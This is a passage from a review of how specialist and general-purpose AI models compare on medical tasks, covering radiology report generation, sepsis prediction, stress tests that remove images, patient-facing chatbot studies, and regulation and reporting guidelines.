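| LLaVA-1.5, two sizes | 1.57–3.05 | 39.57–40.09 |
| Trained selector | 24.17 | 57.86 |
| Best generator for each image | 27.70 | 59.60 |

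The specialists CheXagent-8B and CheXpert Plus had the best average scores, but all three general-purpose Qwen3-VL models beat MAIRA-2, another specialist. Only LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, scored very low, and later LLaVA models did much better. MAIRA-2 can also use earlier scans and side views, so testing it on single images may underestimate its performance.

The best single generator scored 16.33, but picking the best report for each image would have scored 27.70. The best model can vary by image, and an average can obscure this because it depends on the mix of patients. Suppose model A scores 25 on normal X-rays and 5 on abnormal ones, while model B scores 12 and 18. If 70% of the X-rays are normal, A averages 19 and B averages 13.8. If 30% are normal, A averages 11 and B averages 16.2, so a hospital with this mix would choose the wrong model if it relied on the first ranking.

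However, selection would achieve less than 27.70 in practice, because finding the highest-scoring report for each image requires the reference report. The highest of 19 scores will be well above average even if the models are equally good and their scores on each image differ only by chance. If the 19 scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 1.84 standard deviations above their mean. The generators averaged 10.8, so a standard deviation of about 9 points on each image would be enough to produce 27.70.

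Saha and colleagues show that the differences between generators are partly predictable. They trained a selector to choose a generator for each X-ray without seeing the reference report. The selector compares the new X-ray with a few dozen others for which it already has each generator's output, and gives more weight to similar images. It scored 24.17 on the test images, closing about 69% of the gap between CheXagent-8B and the best possible choice.

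In one example, the X-ray showed a mass-like density near the heart. Several simpler selectors chose CheXagent-8B, which reported clear lungs. The new selector chose a CheXpert Plus model, which reported an abnormality, but in the right lung. The reference report placed the mass in the left lung, which the model had described as clear.

The selector's large gain was also limited to the measure it was trained on. Its RaTEScore was 57.86, only 0.8 above that of the best single generator. The selector may have partly learned which generator's wording was most likely to match the reference. Of the top two generators, CheXagent-8B led by 0.23 on RadGraph F1 but trailed by 2 on RaTEScore, so a small lead in average score is a weak reason to choose one generator over another.

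### Can a generator beat a fixed normal report?

A comparison between two generators can't show whether either is useful. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) added a baseline that ignores the image and returns the same normal report for every patient, like the normal template a radiologist might start from and edit. They tested 10 chest X-ray generators and 13 CT generators on seven public datasets.

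The method counts errors by using a language model to split each report into separate findings, match the findings between the two reports, and grade every difference by clinical importance. Radiologists checked the results for 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

Several chest X-ray generators left fewer significant errors than the normal template, but most CT generators left more. A simplified count explains how this can happen. If the reference contains N significant abnormalities, the template misses all of them, so it has N errors. A generator that describes C of them correctly and adds U unsupported ones has

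errors = (N − C) + U

A report generator makes more errors than a template that lists no abnormalities whenever it adds more unsupported findings than it describes correctly. For a scan with five abnormalities, a generator that finds two, misses three and adds three unsupported findings makes six errors, while the template makes five. Corbière and colleagues found that most CT generators added more unsupported findings than they described correctly.

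This count, like other scores based on a reference report, penalises correct findings that the radiologist left out. The template also misses every abnormality, so it is useless for finding disease. But a radiologist who has to delete three invented findings to gain two correct ones may not save any time.

CT reports are harder to generate than chest X-ray reports, partly because the model has much more to process. A CT volume produces thousands of image tokens, and some CT generators write nearly the same report for every patient.

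### Brain scans from routine care

Researchers at the University of Michigan tried to solve this problem with much more hospital data. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroVFM, an image model trained on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes from 20 years of routine care. *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2026.

The team trained NeuroVFM without reports or labels. They hid about 85% of each scan volume and trained the model to predict an internal representation of the hidden part from the rest. For example, it might receive the scalp and outer brain and have to predict the structures deep inside. They then connected NeuroVFM to Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and used summaries of the radiologists' reports to train the pair to list each scan's main findings.

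One test compared the NeuroVFM system with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 scans, divided equally between urgent, routine and unremarkable cases. A separate language model used each system's list of findings and the reason for the scan to decide how urgent the case was. The NeuroVFM system did best.

The general models could not accept whole volumes, so the researchers gave them every other slice, at 224 × 224 pixels. GPT-5 received up to 15 image series per study, or about 360 slices, while Claude received only four, or about 96 slices. The most common number of series was 12 for an MRI study and five for CT, so GPT-5's limit covered a typical study but Claude's did not. This makes the comparison with GPT-5 much fairer than the one with Claude, although half the slices were missing for both.

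The researchers then tested the systems on new patients for a week. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), the systems processed more than 1,100 scans. The NeuroVFM system judged urgency correctly for 92.6% of them, compared with 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5. All the scans came from the health system that had supplied NeuroVFM's training data, so the test does not show how well NeuroVFM would perform at other health systems.

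*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, November 2026), the same group's follow-up paper, addresses some of these weaknesses. The group trained Neuro-VL on more than 900,000 studies and tested it on reports from Michigan and two outside collections. This time the general models, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4, received every slice. A language model compared each pair of reports with the radiologist's and chose the better one or marked them as tied.

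Across 3,933 studies, Neuro-VL's reports were preferred to GPT-5.4's in about 71% of comparisons and to Gemma 4's in about 83%, excluding ties. They were also preferred in both outside collections, so familiarity with the patients and house style can't fully explain Neuro-VL's lead.

GPT-5.4 came closer to Neuro-VL when the models had to describe what had changed between two scans of the same patient taken at different times. On 734 such pairs, a version of Neuro-VL with extra training on paired scans won about 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

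The study also suggests that general models are catching up with the older specialist, NeuroVFM. Zhao and colleagues asked nearly 32,000 questions about the scans. NeuroVFM can't answer questions, so GPT-5.4 answered them from NeuroVFM's written findings. These answers were on average about 7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.4's answers from the scans themselves. NeuroVFM lists only the main findings, so it may leave out details needed to answer the questions. Still, GPT-5.4 got more of the information it needed from the scans than from NeuroVFM's findings.

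GPT-5.4's main weakness was that it often accepted false suggestions. The researchers gave both models 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal and measured how often each model described no significant abnormality.

| Wording of the request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes an abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes an abnormality in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

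This matters for report writing because doctors often name a suspected disease when they order a scan. In one case, GPT-5.4 received a normal MRI with a history of fever and neurological symptoms, and it described something like a collection of pus. The researchers had trained Neuro-VL on examples of false assumptions, so the test measures a skill it was trained for. A general model might also improve if its instructions included a warning about such assumptions, but the researchers did not report testing this.

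### Putting existing reports into a standard format

Some report work involves no images, as when hospitals may want to turn free-text reports into a standard layout, with findings sorted by organ and conclusions numbered by importance. *Structuring Radiology Reports* (Moll, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained for this task with open language models of up to 70 billion parameters.

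Researchers had GPT-4 restructure 182,962 chest X-ray reports and used the results as training data. The test set had 223 reports that five radiologists had reviewed. The best small model, a BERT2BERT with 278 million parameters, used one BERT network to process the original report and another to generate the restructured one.

Llama-3-70B reached 98.9% of the small model's GREEN score when its prompt included instructions and solved examples. Fine-tuned Llama models with 3 billion parameters or more scored slightly higher than the small model on the findings section, but none beat its average score across the findings and impression sections.

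This table compares the small model with two fine-tuned Llama models. The accuracy measure is F1 for 55 disease labels.

| | BERT2BERT | Llama-3-3B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Training time | 2.1 hours | 15.0 hours | 44.5 hours on four GPUs |
| Time per report | 3.1 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 37.7 seconds on four GPUs |
| Cost per report | $0.0043 | $0.015 | $0.21 |

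At these prices, 100,000 reports would cost $430 with the small model and $21,000 with the largest, Llama-3-70B. On four GPUs, Llama-3-70B took 12 times as long as the small model and cost about 49 times as much. Moll and colleagues also report that it took over 400 times as long per report on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The model needs about 141 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the computer probably had to keep moving parts of it in and out of the GPU's memory.

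The accuracy comparison has limits too. The 70-billion-parameter model trained for only one pass through the data, compared with five for the other language models, so more training might have improved it. The scoring also gave no credit for an organ's findings if the heading was wrong, such as "Lungs" instead of "Lungs and Airways", so prompted models could lose points even when the medical content was correct.

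Moll and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the main comparison because it had written the training examples and the drafts that the radiologists reviewed. The small model had learned to imitate a general model, so its success shows that a hospital can use a large model once to create training data and then run a much cheaper one every day. It doesn't show that task-specific models can be developed without a general model.

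### What expert readers found

Error counts by human readers are the most direct evidence about which reports are safer, but few studies include them for both kinds of model. In the Michigan study, a neuroimaging expert checked the NeuroVFM and GPT-5 reports for missed key findings, clinically significant invented findings and confusion between left and right. About 10% of NeuroVFM's key findings were wrong, compared with about 20% of GPT-5's. NeuroVFM also invented fewer findings and confused left and right less often.

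Three experts then compared the two reports for each scan without knowing which model had written them. Kondepudi and colleagues put all the reports in the same format to make the source harder to guess. The experts preferred NeuroVFM's reports more than twice as often as GPT-5's. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.718, where 1 is perfect agreement.

All three readers were members of the research team, and one of them counted the errors alone, which weakens the evidence. The researchers left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of this part because it had done worse at judging urgency, so the error counts don't cover it.

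Two radiologists in the Lingshu study also judged reports without knowing their source. They rated Lingshu above GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL on all six qualities, including safety and completeness, and the gap was larger for reports than for diagnosis. These ratings support the automatic scores, but an average safety rating does not measure how many dangerous errors remain.

AZoLifeSciences reports that during the week of testing on new patients, NeuroVFM's findings left out the critical abnormality in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, or about one in seven.

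## What does a benchmark win say about readiness for the clinic?

Most comparisons so far scored models on old records, where the outcome was already known and nobody had to act on the prediction. Even NeuroVFM's test on a week of new brain scans measured only accuracy. A model can pass such tests and still not help a patient, because a correct prediction helps only if it arrives in time, reaches someone who believes it, and leads to a treatment that works.

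### From old records to patient outcomes

Researchers usually move a clinical model towards patients in steps.

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model scores past patients from one source | Whether the data contain a usable signal |
| External validation | The model scores patients from another hospital or period | Whether accuracy depends on one hospital's codes, scanners or patients |
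| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the results | Late or missing data, breakdowns, the number of alerts per day |
| Supervised use | Staff see the results and make the decisions | Whether people notice, trust and act on them |
| Outcome trial | Some patients get care with the model and others without | Whether patients do better |

Running a model on live data without showing clinicians its predictions can expose faults that a retrospective test misses. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 10:00 and the laboratory files the lactate result at 11:15. If the archive lists the result under 10:00, the model can use it in a retrospective test for a prediction at 10:30, even though a live system would not have it yet.

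An outcome trial is necessary because even a correct alert may not change the patient's outcome. The doctor may have started antibiotics an hour before the alert, or the patient may have an illness that no treatment can reverse.

News coverage can make an early step look like a late one. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* described a study in which Microsoft's system diagnosed cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The study was a controlled simulation, so it did not test the last three steps. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes a similar point about report writing. A model that finds errors researchers inserted into old reports has not yet reduced errors in live reporting.

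### The Epic sepsis model

Small specialist models fail these steps too. The best-known case is a logistic regression model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, as reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Across several external validations, its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according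 to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely cause was a form of label leakage. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from gradient-boosted trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, collecting the scores as the model produced them in daily use.

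| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's results also roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, unlike the first version's results at Michigan.

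Even with the improved AUROC, the model raises many false alarms. Among 1,000 Michigan encounters, 41 patients have sepsis. The model flags 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who don't have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The threshold matters as much as the model. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients whom Michigan's would catch.

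The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis before then. That removed 30.1% of Michigan's cases. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

How researchers count predictions also changes the result. The AUROCs in the table are calculated with each encounter as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When each score had to predict sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, the same model had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse who receives alerts all day experiences.

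The study could also have overestimated accuracy. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful alert could be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new model, which is some evidence against this. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Do alerts help patients?

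A weak model can help if the hospital responds to it well. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of the first Epic model at MetroHealth. For half of 598 emergency patients, the system displayed a flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

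This trial is better evidence of benefit than any AUROC in this field, and the model it tested performed poorly in validation. But the trial was small and took place at one hospital, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much to the benefit as the model's predictions.

In *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis. After two emergency departments in San Diego started using it, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in care could explain part of the drop.

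Many studies of alerts report only how early the warning came. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a model that used continuous readings from wearable sensors to predict deterioration up to 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts. The extra hours are useful only if staff can act on the warning in that time, and lead time doesn't measure whether they can.

No comparable outcome trial in these comparisons has tested a prompted general model as a risk predictor. The products that doctors use to look up answers also lack such trials. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems" will improve patient outcomes. Adam Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. That defence is fair for a drug-dose look-up but much less convincing for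 a tool that offers a second opinion on a difficult case.

### AI drafts in the reading room

Report generators have more evidence from live use than prompted risk predictors do. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied radiologists at Northwestern Medicine who edited AI drafts during ordinary work. Across 11,980 readings, documentation took 15.5% less time than without the drafts (about 160 seconds instead of 189). Radiologists who checked the reports found no change in clinical accuracy or text quality.

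The benefit was speed, about half a minute per X-ray. Because this was a cohort study without random assignment, other differences between the readings with and without a draft could account for some of the gain.

A prospective study of Janus-Pro-CXR found that reports were better when radiologists had an AI draft. Two junior radiologists read each patient's X-ray, one with a draft and one without, and a senior radiologist finalised the result. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports an average quality score of 4.36 out of 5 with the draft and 4.12 without. Scores with the draft also varied less (standard deviation 0.50 against 0.80), so the drafts may have helped most with the weakest reports.

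The two results are compatible because junior radiologists have more room to improve, and the Northwestern study mostly measured the effect of drafts that save typing. Neither study followed patients to find out whether a better or faster report changed their treatment.

Human supervision of a model does not guarantee that either will catch the other's errors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists assisted by AI were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists working without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

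### Taking away the image

A model can also reach the right answer for a reason that won't hold in a clinic. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* by altering multiple-choice questions that come with medical images. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

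Most of the tests use cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For 175 of them, clinicians agreed that the image was needed to answer the question. Each question has five options, so random guessing would average 20% accuracy.

| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 743 questions, with image | 80.9% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| All 743 questions, no image | 67.6% | 65.0% | 37.3% |
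| 175 image-dependent questions, with image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 46.3% |
| The same, no image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 3.4% |
| The same, no image, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| The same, no image, wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o scored far below chance when it wasn't given the image because it often refused to answer. Refusing to answer without the image is the best response for a clinic, but the scoring counts it as an error.

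GPT-5 answered 38% of the image-dependent questions correctly without the image. Its score fell to exactly 20% when the researchers kept the correct answer but replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones, which suggests that the extra points came from clues in the original wrong options. Question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model can learn that pattern or remember the set of options from a published case.

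The reordering result is weaker than Gu and colleagues suggest. Reordering lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points (ten questions) without the image and raised it by 4.6 points (eight questions) with the image. They treat the loss as a sign of shortcuts and the gain as probable noise, but the two changes are about the same size.

In another test, researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. Both models still did much better than chance, so they must have used the new image in many cases.

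The researchers also read the models' explanations. They found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image, and that some step-by-step reasoning built on an early misreading. They describe these patterns with examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini.

In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the reasoning of the best language model for each task from 1 to 5. Zhu and colleagues report a mean score for clinical accuracy and safety of only 2.80 for predicting readmission from discharge summaries and 3.41 for predicting death from coded records, although the best AUROC was slightly lower on the second task. When a model wrongly predicted a high risk, the most common fault was an incorrect or invented fact. The explanation may therefore be an unreliable way for a doctor to check a prediction.

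One good objection to the stress tests is that hospitals don't remove an X-ray and then require a choice from five answers. Another, raised in the review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, is that robustness tests can be clinically unrealistic, for instance by using data that are tidier or more complete than routine records. The tests are better evidence about what a benchmark measures than about how often a model would harm a patient.

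The other objection is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Newer models look safer on some tests. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which scored 20 models on 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, though it was not statistically distinguishable from the next four models. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than sending every patient for urgent care.

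Newer models are weaker with images than with text. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test of ten models on low back pain, found 88.4% accuracy on text questions but poor diagnostic scores when the models received only images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and found a fault much like the one Gu and colleagues reported. Such tests are therefore still needed, although the 2025 percentages are out of date.

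### When the public asks the questions

The largest gap between a model's score and its usefulness appeared in a study of ordinary people. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

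The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

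Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

Information was lost at two points. First, participants often gave the models too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the scenario. Second, participants failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which was hardly better than the models' full list.

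The models made errors too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions matched to scenarios on which participants scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models that played patients, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of the human participants. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could miss poor results with real people.

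All three models are old, and the participants were acting out an illness they didn't have. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising urgent cases and at asking for relevant context, which might have helped in those 16 conversations. But this is the developer's own assessment, and repeating the UK study with the newer model would test it directly. The answer matters because more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

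An independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, found serious errors. Researchers used 60 written cases instead of real users and presented each case under 16 conditions. In 52% of responses to emergency cases, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. For some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised waiting 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model.

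### What accuracy tables leave out

OpenAI's reply raises a problem for any hospital. If a developer keeps changing a model, published test results may apply to a version that no longer exists, and the hospital may not know when its own version changed. The safest arrangement is for the hospital to use a fixed version and rerun a set of local test cases before each upgrade.

A model that never changes has the opposite problem, because the hospital changes around it. The laboratory may adopt a more sensitive blood test, a new scanner may produce sharper images, or the hospital may start to admit sicker patients. The differences between Michigan and MetroHealth show how much the same program's results can vary with its setting, and one hospital can change in similar ways over ten years.

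Papers also often omit subgroup results. Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major gap. This check is less precise for small groups. MetroHealth had 30 Asian patients with sepsis, and by the Hanley–McNeil formula an AUROC of 0.90 from 30 cases has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. The definition of sepsis can also hide a gap, because it counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss are counted as not having it.

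Delay and cost depend on how often the model runs. A hospital with 500 patients would need 48,000 predictions a day to update each patient's score every 15 minutes, as the Epic model does. At the speeds Gupta and colleagues measured, XGBoost would need about ten seconds of computing a day. Their 7-billion-parameter Mistral would need four hours on a GPU. That is affordable, but a far larger model that reasons at length before each answer might not be.

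Privacy is easier to protect when a hospital runs the model itself. Apart from closed commercial products, every specialist model in these comparisons is small enough for a hospital to run. Zhu and colleagues point out that open general models such as DeepSeek also let a hospital keep records on its own computers. A hospital that runs its own copy can also decide when to update it.

### Narrow devices and general models

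The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to its intended use, and European device law works in much the same way. This suits a specialist model because its maker can state that the software detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, test that claim and apply for permission to sell it for that purpose.

A general model has no single intended use, so two tools with the same weights can face different rules. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot does not usually present it as a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, but a company that builds a diagnostic product on the same model may have to apply to the FDA.

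US law exempts some clinical advice software from medical device rules, provided clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a system that drafts reports from X-rays falls under the device rules whether it uses a specialist or a general model. Developers can still publish results before they have clearance. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues present a radiology reporting model that they say "has not been cleared for clinical use".

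Updates to a narrow device are also easier to regulate. The FDA can approve in advance a plan that states which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test them. A company that uses another developer's general model may not know what the next version will change, so it would have trouble writing such a plan.

Utah is trying a different approach that loosens oversight as cases accumulate. Under a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

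| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Case counts give limited assurance about rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The upper limit is 3% after 100 faultless prescriptions and 0.6% after 500. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for acne creams, where a mistake usually causes a rash, but it would be far too high for a drug with a fatal interaction. For that drug, the same schedule would need many more cases at each stage. The count should probably also restart with each new version of the model, since the earlier cases tested a different system.

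### Reporting guidelines

Journals use checklists to make authors disclose what a reader needs to judge a study. Four of them apply to the work described here.

| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks for that comparisons often omit |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Prediction models | The reason for the sample size, calibration, results for subgroups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Exact model version and dates of use, full prompts and settings, possible overlap with training data |
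| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, who dropped out and why, how the reference diagnosis was made |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients | How staff used the advice, errors and harms, changes to the system during the study |

Several weaknesses in the earlier comparisons would have been easier to spot if the papers had reported these items. Zhu and colleagues would have had to explain why they used a test with 17 deaths. They would also have had to describe who entered the study, which would show whether their readmission test included patients who had died in hospital. Wong and colleagues did follow TRIPOD+AI, and their paper gives the exclusions and thresholds that made it possible to recalculate how many septic patients the model caught at Michigan.

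*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), a review of applications and governance, found that researchers do not yet apply standard evaluation methods consistently. The checklists also govern only what a paper discloses. A study can complete every item of TRIPOD+AI and still describe a model that no hospital should use. Only DECIDE-AI covers what happened when clinicians were shown the model's advice.
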